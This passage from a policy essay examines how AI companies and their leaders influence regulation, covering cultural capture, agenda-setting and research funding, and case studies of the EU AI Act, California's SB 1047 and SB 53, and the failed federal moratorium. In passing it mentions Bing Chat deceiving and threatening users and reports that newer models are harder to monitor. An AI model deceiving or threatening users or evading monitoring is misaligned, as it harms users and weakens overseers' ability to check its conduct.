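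The best evidence that this route changes policy concerns RAND, a large think tank that advises the US government. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In RAND's defence, governments have asked for its help since the 1940s. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

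Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and still funds work on AI risk. Horizon continues to recruit fellows and lists them on its website. Outsiders can therefore find out who pays whom, whereas they cannot find out as much about a private dinner. What fellows tell their offices remains confidential, as it does for other staff.

### Have officials taken over a leader's view of human survival?

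There is no public evidence that contact with a technology leader has led any official to accept the replacement of humanity, or that any senior official in the United States or Britain accepts it at all.

The evidence on extinction risk is a little stronger. Sunak started to mention the risk in public after meeting three people who had warned about it, but he described it in much weaker terms than they did and had several other sources. Trump has met most of the same people more often and still calls for faster AI development. Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of an AI catastrophe and worried about it, then asked what would happen if America paused and China didn't. Kokotajlo had resigned from OpenAI and was criticising the AI companies, so his published forecast reached the vice president without any chief executive's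 help.

To show that an official got a view from a technology leader, one would need to know what the official thought beforehand and rule out other sources of the same view, such as newspapers and the official's own staff. Memoirs sometimes provide this evidence, but guest lists cannot.

### Why status may persuade without payment

Cultural capture is influence that works through shared identity, social ties or high status, without payment. The law professor James Kwak developed the idea in a 2014 essay on the financial crisis because he thought bribes and job offers could not fully explain why American regulators had been so lenient with the banks. He argued that regulators are more likely to accept arguments from people they identify with, look up to or meet socially, even when they are sincerely trying to serve the public.

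This kind of influence is likely to work well in AI policy. Ministers can't check whether superintelligence is three years away, and experts disagree, so ministers may be tempted to judge the speaker instead of the argument. Someone who has built a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars seems to know about the future. In interviews by Wei and colleagues, 7 of 17 experts mentioned cultural capture through status as a way for the industry to influence AI policy, while 15 mentioned agenda-setting.

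In a 2020 essay about his conversion to Catholicism, Vance wrote that a talk Thiel gave at Yale Law School in 2011 was the most significant moment of his time there. Thiel had not yet employed Vance or given him any money. Sunak, who studied at Stanford, ended his AI summit by interviewing Musk on stage, and several commentators thought the prime minister looked like the junior partner. Neither example shows that an official changed a policy out of admiration.

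The idea is too easy to apply, because any official who agrees with a famous person might be in awe of him or might have heard a good argument. Deferring to someone who knows more is often right, and the heads of frontier developers do know things that ministers don't.

An experiment could separate the influence of status from that of expertise. Researchers would give congressional or ministerial staff the same short memo on an AI policy and tell them, at random, that its author was a celebrated chief executive, an unnamed senior engineer at the same company, or a professor in the field. The engineer would know at least as much about the models as the chief executive, so if staff found the memo more convincing under the famous name, status would be the likely reason. A second memo, on a subject where the chief executive has no special knowledge, such as farm subsidies, would test this even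 more cleanly. To find out whether views about human survival spread in this way, the researchers could ask staff how likely extinction is and whether humanity's replacement would be acceptable, both before and after they read a memo on the subject.

Staff might guess the purpose of the study, and a memo is a poor substitute for meeting someone like Elon Musk in person. Records of real meetings could help with both problems. The British lists give dates, so a researcher could compare what ministers said about AI before and after they met a company head with what other ministers said over the same months. But ministers who ask to meet AI executives are already interested in AI, as Sunak was. Ministers whose meetings fell through at the last minute because of a snap vote or a cancelled flight would make a better comparison group, if governments kept a record of those meetings.

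## Influence over what policymakers know and discuss

A company can influence a law before anyone drafts it. Lawmakers first have to hear about a problem, form an idea of its causes and learn what they could do about it. Political scientists call influence over this stage agenda-setting. AI companies are well placed to set the agenda because they know things about their models that officials cannot look up. They also fund a good deal of AI research, and Congress invites their executives to testify.

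A leader's view of human survival could influence policy in this way even if the leader never asks for a specific rule. For instance, officials might come to share the leader's belief that superintelligence is inevitable.

### Who holds the facts

In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a web-browsing chatbot that sometimes deceived or threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A regulator who wanted to know whether a more powerful model might behave the same way would have had to ask Microsoft.

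Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues gave similar examples, saying that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models and that companies publicise responsible uses of AI partly to suggest that rules are unnecessary. Secrecy leaves officials equally uninformed even when a company has better reasons for it, such as keeping its methods from competitors or criminals.

A lack of evidence can then become an argument against regulation. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, has argued that lawmakers should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks, the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. Casper and colleagues point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also called for more research to delay action. They think the argument is particularly weak against rules requiring companies to disclose information, since those rules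 would produce the missing evidence.

The comparison with tobacco is limited because scientists had strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused cancer, whereas nobody has data on what a superintelligence would do. Some academics who are sceptical of the industry also want lawmakers to avoid acting on speculative estimates. But if lawmakers require direct evidence of harm before acting on extinction risk, that evidence will always come too late to be useful.

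### Who pays for the research

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science academics it examined had worked for a big technology company or received money from one.

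*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes several such arrangements. Some academics receive a company salary while publishing under a university's name. Companies also sponsor doctorates and conferences, including conferences on the harms of algorithms. Universities rarely own enough computers to study the largest models, so researchers often need a company's help to do so.

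Money can shape research without changing anyone's opinion. One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study observed that companies can support academics who already agree with them. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe can do the same. Even if each researcher is honest, officials will still hear more from the well-funded side.

Officials can take authors' company ties into account only if they know about them. Casper and colleagues found that a 2024 article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy didn't list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. The authors later disclosed in a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the companies.

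None of this shows how much research would have come out differently with other funding. Birhane and colleagues call the industry's influence an emergency in a paper they presented at one of the conferences they say big technology companies sponsor. Sponsorship evidently doesn't prevent all criticism, though it may still affect which questions seem worth asking.

### Counting influence in interviews and news stories

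Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, and ten people from think tanks, campaign groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The table gives the number of interviews in which experts considered each kind of influence important.

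| Kind of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and testimony | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
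| Donations and gifts | Campaign money and personal benefits | 4 |

The experts described how companies set the agenda. They said companies tell officials that regulation would lose the United States an arms race with China. Companies also draw attention to chatbots and image generators, and away from the use of AI by the police and the army. And they shift debates about who should control AI to technical details, where campaigners can't compete. One expert compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

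These interviews are useful because much of the influence is private, and a congressional staffer has seen meetings that leave no public record. But the interviewers showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which mattered most, which may have prompted some answers. The experts who mentioned agenda-setting had not necessarily seen it change a law, and all fifteen could share a mistaken impression. The results are also dated. Donations came up as important in only four interviews, but the interviews took place before AI super PACs had raised tens of millions of dollars.

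Birhane and colleagues looked for capture in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and found 249 instances of them. They took 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters stories from the months around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

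Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% of the collection and 5% of the Reuters stories. People interested in capture tend to save articles about lobbyists, so the Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news. They are still a poor guide to how much lobbying goes on, because most of it never makes the news.

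The results also depended heavily on the researchers' judgement. Two of them read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled differences by discussion and dropped cases where they couldn't agree.

Birhane and colleagues define capture much more broadly than Wei and colleagues, who require both influence on policymakers and a harmful policy outcome. A company that breaks copyright law counts towards the total of 249 even if no official changed any policy. Birhane and colleagues say they didn't try to measure the extent of capture or its effect on rules, so the total can't support the claim that the industry has captured AI policy.

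News stories are better evidence of the arguments that companies and their allies make in public. Birhane and colleagues found arguments that served to justify capture in 49 of the articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Appeals to the national interest and competitiveness came next. None of the 11 recurring arguments was about extinction, although the British summit was largely about catastrophic risk. But the researchers were looking for arguments against oversight, so they had no reason to record anyone who cited extinction as a reason for more oversight.

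Press coverage is also biased. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of the New York Times's AI coverage, which found that 67% of quotes came from technology companies and 6% from civil society groups. A researcher who relies on newspapers will therefore learn a lot about what executives tell journalists but very little about what they tell ministers.

### Who testified in the Senate

Testimony is one of the few forms of influence that leave a full record. In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach (2026) analysed the hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* to find out which assumptions witnesses and senators shared.

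Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's own list has 21 witnesses. The list labels eight of them simply as tech industry, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and notes a present or past industry connection for five more, including critics of the industry such as Gary Marcus. Industry was well represented, but some witnesses came from outside it.

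According to Leach, three assumptions prevailed. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems couldn't. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later included curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without mentioning that qualification. Academics were optimistic too. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the call for a pause in AI development, estimated that success in building human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

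Witnesses and senators also tended to assume that AI was inevitable and that the success of American AI companies served American values. Blumenthal said of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted AI that strengthened democracy.

The order of events doesn't always fit Leach's argument that industry supplied these assumptions and senators adopted them. At the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle", but the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image didn't testify until the third. Booker may have heard it from the industry earlier, read it in a newspaper or thought of it himself. Leach coded the testimony alone and gives examples instead of counts, so it is hard to tell how often anyone disagreed.

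Blumenthal still wanted strict rules despite these assumptions. In September 2023 he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most sophisticated models. He seems to have dismissed a pause because he believed AI was inevitable. A senator can share that belief with the successionists and still be appalled by the future they hope for.

### What companies write to regulators

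Before a federal agency adopts a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has warned that this process is open to "information capture", in which well-funded participants gain an advantage by submitting huge amounts of technical material.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in AI policy. They started with 13,698 comments from 40 dockets, the public files that agencies keep on a proposed rule or request for information. After removing duplicates and very short submissions, they used AI models to help find and classify the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments.

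Businesses supplied less evidence than Wagner's theory would suggest. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. The researchers estimate that a business comment of typical length cited about four sources and a university comment nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses.

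Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone don't look like a means of information capture. Their finding is good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations, but weaker evidence about companies' overall information advantage, because the most valuable facts a frontier developer has are unpublished. OpenAI can tell an agency how its own model behaves without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source.

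Businesses may also leave detailed work to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other type of organisation, so agencies heard from them often even if each comment contained less evidence.

The study doesn't show whether any of the evidence changed a rule. Many of the dockets haven't led to regulation yet, and agencies can acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

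Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence it submits. However, they analyzed businesses as a group and didn't check whether the companies that call for evidence are the same ones that fail to provide it.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics think warnings about extinction are a harmful form of agenda-setting. In a 2023 editorial, the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that disputes the editorial, quotes its claim that such "fearmongering narratives" are not constructive. On this view, discussing superintelligence takes officials' time away from biased hiring software and fake pornography. Companies may welcome the distraction, because a law against a future danger costs them less than a law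 against something they already sell.

Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps. Critics would have to show that hype increased, that talk of extinction caused the increase, and that the hype made people neglect present harms. The second step is doubtful because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear, since people saw for themselves that a machine could hold a conversation.

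*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested whether the distraction occurs among the public. The experiments were run in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various risks.

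The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by roughly a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make people less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for running many tests, and it didn't appear in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

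This is strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry and use it up on extinction. However, the participants answered right after reading one set of headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. Participants could also give every risk a high rating, whereas a committee that spends a day on superintelligence can't spend the same day on hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

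The limited evidence about institutions is mixed. Before the British summit in 2023, more than 100 trade unions, charities and other signatories complained to Rishi Sunak that its focus on frontier models left out the people AI was already affecting. The summit is a clear case of one topic dominating an event. But two of the six Senate hearings that Leach studied were about present harms to journalism and from election deepfakes. The EU's AI Act has rules for discrimination by AI systems as well as for catastrophic risks from the most capable models. Leach thinks the senators did neglect present harms, but mainly because they were so impressed by AI's promised benefits.

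### Safety work as a reason not to regulate

Companies can also use their work on safety to argue that they need less oversight. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine privacy tools, measures against bias, evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as "mechanisms of legal influence". One of their examples is federated learning, which trains a model on data spread over many devices without gathering it in one place. A company that uses this method might tell a regulator that privacy rules written for central databases shouldn't apply. According to Tran and colleagues' summary, Yew and Judge show that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies.

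Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had a similar worry about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety promises from 2023, and about the voluntary commitments companies made to the Biden White House. They thought such promises "essentially set[] the agenda for regulation", because lawmakers start from what companies already do. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the industry's power, makes the same complaint in *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* about the research agreements the US AI Safety Institute signed with AI companies in 2024. It thinks the agreements showed that the government had let industry expertise take the lead.

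A safety technique that works well can also serve as an argument against regulation, so its political usefulness doesn't prove that it is a sham. A more revealing test is whether a company that adopts a safeguard would accept a law requiring it. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 fits Yew and Judge's account because it is voluntary, but their account explains less well why Anthropic, one of the signatories, has also asked for binding rules.

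### Planning for the day after

In September 2026, people in the industry quickly changed what Congress was talking about. Within three days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency". Coxon had no lobbyists and had just given up his job, so influencing what Congress discusses doesn't always require a company's money.

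Congress did not agree on what to do. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that a Senate committee was holding bipartisan talks on AI, and that OpenAI was the most supportive company. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence". According to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026), the executives were becoming "a monumental political liability" by late October.

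A disaster could break the deadlock, and AI companies are preparing for one. On 9 October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that the industry was planning for worst-case scenarios and that top executives at Anthropic were involved. Such planning sets the agenda if it extends to the laws Congress might pass after a disaster, because frightened lawmakers want to act fast and tend to use whatever proposal is ready.

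Drug regulation offers a precedent. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to prove their drugs were effective, even though the problem with thalidomide was its safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been promoting a drug bill since before the scandal, and public alarm finally gave him the votes for it.

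A company whose leaders expect a catastrophe would be negligent not to plan for it, and planning for one doesn't mean wanting it. But a company with a draft law ready when a catastrophe struck could push to get it passed, as Senator Estes Kefauver did with his drug bill after the thalidomide disaster, while groups with less money were still working out what had happened.

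## Four cases of industry pressure on AI rules

An AI law that contains something a company asked for might have contained it without the request, though critics often conclude that the company influenced the law. Legislators hear from hundreds of groups, so most clauses match what somebody wanted. Such a match isn't capture under Wei and colleagues' definition unless industry influenced the law.

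To separate influence from coincidence, it helps to ask what companies requested and when, what text changed afterwards, what else could explain the change, and whether anyone's view on human extinction played a part.

A word-for-word match between a company's lobbying and a law is stronger evidence of influence than a broad match, because it is less likely to occur without effective lobbying. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's lobbying affected a law. The company asked for a delay, and the law includes one. If a delay was 90% likely with effective lobbying and 60% likely without it, because officials were behind schedule anyway, the estimate should rise only to 60%. If the law instead repeats an odd phrase from the company's paper, which was 30% likely with effective lobbying and 3% likely without it, the estimate should rise to about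 91%.

Computers can find such matches on a large scale. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) compares lobby groups' position papers with politicians' speeches. Similar texts don't show who influenced whom, since lobbyists also seek out politicians who already agree with them. Official minutes, dated letters and admissions by lawmakers are better evidence. What companies failed to get also matters, because someone who starts from a law's weakest clauses and looks for a matching lobby paper will find only successes.

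### The EU AI Act: OpenAI and the "high-risk" label

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by their use. A system that helps decide who gets a job or a loan is "high-risk", and its provider must meet requirements such as transparency and human oversight. The European Commission's 2021 proposal said very little about models that can be used for almost anything, and lawmakers later considered treating them all as high-risk.

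OpenAI objected early to the high-risk label, according to European Commission records that Perrigo (2023) obtained through freedom of information requests for *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. Three OpenAI employees told officials in June 2022 that they were worried about the label. In a seven-page paper sent that September, the company argued that GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself. It recommended scrapping an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if it produced text or images that people might mistake for human work. It also asked for exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions.

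The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and no longer included the amendment. Lawmakers had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

However, Google and Microsoft had already argued that the duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a risky purpose. Officials could also have reached that conclusion themselves, because the Act was organized around how AI is used. Parliament's text still gave the makers of "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data, new duties to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose copyrighted training material. OpenAI said it supported a separate category for these models, but Sam Altman had "a lot" of criticisms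 of the Act and said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He soon withdrew the threat. The dated requests are moderately good evidence that OpenAI influenced the text, though other companies had made similar arguments.

None of the requests that Perrigo describes concerned extinction. Altman signed the Center for AI Safety's statement two weeks before Parliament voted, and earlier that month he had told the US Senate that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Wanting superintelligence to be licensed doesn't contradict opposing a high-risk label for a program that drafts job descriptions. But Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained, fairly, that OpenAI asked politicians for regulation and then resisted when they proposed some.

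As a group, technology companies were not unusually hostile to the Act. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), a study of responses to the EU's public consultation, found that they saw less risk in AI than other businesses did but asked for equally strict legislation. The study suggests that the companies may have wanted predictable rules.

### The EU AI Act: France, Germany and foundation models

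Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member states. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper in which they called for codes of conduct for foundation models, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

Two start-ups, the French developer Mistral AI and its German counterpart Aleph Alpha, had been asking for something similar. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes how they gained access to their governments. Mistral had 22 employees, and its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former minister who had said while in office that "we need more regulation". Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and it argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models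 themselves. The German government adopted this position.

The best evidence comes from Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, Dust. After a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron, he wrote that for the first time in his life he had been able to "say something one week" and see the state announce it the next. His account is firsthand, though he may have overstated his influence.

The final deal, reached in December after 36 hours of talks, only partly supports the campaigners' conclusion that start-ups and big technology companies "captured" the process. It removed many of the duties Parliament had wanted, and most general-purpose models are now subject only to transparency and copyright rules. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power have heavier obligations, including testing for and reducing serious risks. These rules are binding, and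 the Commission can fine companies that break them. The three governments had wanted neither binding rules nor immediate penalties, so they lost on the main principle, although they got much of the detail they wanted. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

The French and German governments also had their own motives. They wanted European companies that could compete with American ones, and an internal German memo from April 2023 had recommended making the economy ministry more visible on AI because of the press attention. Italy joined them although neither start-up was Italian. Some members of Parliament suspected that Mistral had been acting for Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in Mistral two months after the deal. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the two companies had an arrangement.

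France and Germany based their arguments on competitiveness. Fear of extinction had more influence on the other side of the debate, where the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, had pressed for the Act to cover general-purpose models.

### The EU AI Act: the code of practice

The Act left much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code can more easily show that it complies with the law. Independent experts wrote the drafts, and nearly 400 organisations took part.

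Companies that develop AI models had better access than other groups. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, participants describe special workshops for these developers. Other groups had to submit questions in advance and couldn't unmute themselves in meetings. Google nevertheless complained to the Commission that developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders".

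Two changes between the second and third drafts match specific requests. Google and Microsoft had asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the risks that companies must check to the optional ones, and the third draft moved it. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, had asked that checks on copyright in training data require only "reasonable efforts". The second draft required companies to carry out copyright due diligence on other people's datasets, while the third required them to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

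The change on discrimination is the better evidence because the request was so specific, whereas any lawyer might use the phrase "reasonable efforts". But the drafters may have had their own reason to treat discrimination differently, since it often depends on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and the Act's high-risk rules already cover those uses.

The US government also applied pressure. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn* (Meyer, 2025) reports that politicians who had helped write the Act were worried about both American companies and the Trump administration. It is hard to say which had more influence.

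Industry did not get everything it wanted. The final code of July 2025 still told developers to "identify and comply with rights reservations" when they collect data from the web, according to a European Parliament briefing by EPRS (2025). IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the Commission also refused requests to delay the Act at that time. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

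The extinction debate did influence the final code, which makes developers of the most powerful models assess four risks, including humans losing control of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned that AI could cause human extinction, was among the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter. He is an academic, not a company head, and his concern made the rules stricter. Campaigners who care most about discrimination could fairly say that it lost its place among these risks while loss of control stayed, but the companies' lobbying is a likelier reason than Bengio's fears.

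### The EU AI Act: the delay of 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify and postpone parts of the Act, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the proposal with industry's requests. The trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope had each asked for a delay of at least 12 months after technical standards or guidance became available. Meta had asked for a pause in applying and enforcing the Act.

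The final law postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for those built into products to 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. There was a good practical reason for the delay, although it looks like a large success for industry. The standards that tell companies how to comply were late, which Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives as part of the official reasoning. Birhane and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, was openly advocating deregulation by October 2025. Her enthusiasm went well beyond AI, and the Commission put forward ten simplification packages on subjects from farming to defence.

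Companies other than frontier developers also wanted changes. Talks between Parliament and the governments broke down at one point over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Machinery makers eventually won an exemption from the Act's direct application, although the Commission can set AI requirements for their products under another law.

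Some requests failed, at least in part. The trade groups wanted the deadline to depend on when the standards arrived, but the law has fixed dates. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish compulsory registration of AI systems, and the Commission proposed to drop it for systems whose makers had judged them not to be high-risk after all. The adopted law seems to have kept a registration duty in some form, because Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists changes to the requirement rather than its removal. The law also banned AI systems that undress people in photographs and halved the extra time companies would get to start labelling AI-generated content.

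Few people liked the result. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry thought the wider simplification drive was too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups on the right wanted more deregulation. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes more cosmetic than real.

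The delay has little to do with extinction, since it covers tools such as hiring software. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the delay for a broad pause, and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The pause of the whole Act that Meta requested would have prevented this. Companies still have an advantage because the strictest duties depend largely on what they declare about themselves. Uuk describes an open letter that asks the EU to check those declarations.

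### California's two safety bills

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster, such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, so people who feared extinction were involved from the start.

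The companies disagreed about the bill. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it and said it would hurt start-ups and developers who publish their models' weights. OpenAI opposed it in a letter of August 2024, arguing that Congress should deal with the risks of frontier AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it. Elon Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that the state should probably pass it, although xAI would have had to comply.

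Anthropic first offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. In a July letter, it asked him to drop a proposed new state agency and to stop the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. In August the legislature removed the agency and greatly narrowed the state's power to sue before harm occurred. Wiener said openly that he had accepted amendments from Anthropic. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but said it was not certain.

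These amendments are the clearest example of company influence in the four cases, because a dated letter, a matching change and the bill's own author all support that conclusion. Whether they amount to capture depends on whether they made the bill worse. Anthropic said rigid rules written in advance would soon be out of date. Critics thought a law that applies only after a disaster would be of little use against the kind of disaster the bill addressed.

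Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. This was the result OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted, but his stated reasons differed from theirs. He objected that the bill looked only at a model's size and cost, so it could miss dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security. He rejected OpenAI's main argument, that California should leave the subject to Congress. His stated reasons may not have been his real ones. That month he had spoken about a possible "chilling effect" on the industry, which matters a great deal to California's economy, and Andreessen Horowitz had hired a lobbyist close to him. Opposition from Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress may also help explain the veto. Newsom vetoed roughly one in six of the bills that reached him that year.

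A leader's belief in extinction risk didn't predict their company's position on the bill. Altman and Dario Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement on that risk, yet OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic cautiously supported it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in favour, including some from OpenAI and Google, which both opposed the bill.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. Wiener put these ideas into a second bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. SB 53 dropped the first bill's requirement for a shutdown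 switch and its special liability for disasters. Wiener also removed a plan for independent audits shortly before the final vote.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI had asked California to accept a company's federal or European commitments in place of state ones, and the law grants a small part of that request by letting developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if the state approves one. The outcome was good for companies that preferred publication requirements to liability, but not for those that wanted no state law. However, the academics' report is enough to explain most of what the law contains.

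### The attempt to override state laws

After California showed that states could regulate AI, more companies wanted Congress to stop them. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal relief from state rules it considered burdensome. In May, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted federal preemption.

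In 2024, before OpenAI's letter, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had proposed a "learning period" without state AI rules. Many Republicans also dislike regulation regardless of who benefits. Amodei opposed the ten-year ban in a New York Times article, calling it far too blunt.

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, after a compromise that would have shortened it to five years collapsed. The vote was a heavy defeat for some of the world's richest companies. Anthropic had opposed the moratorium, but it deserves little credit for the result. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, musicians and child-safety groups had all objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who withdrew from the compromise, was worried about children and her state's music industry. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill,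 came closest to expressing a worry about advanced AI when she said that nobody knew what it would be capable of in ten years.

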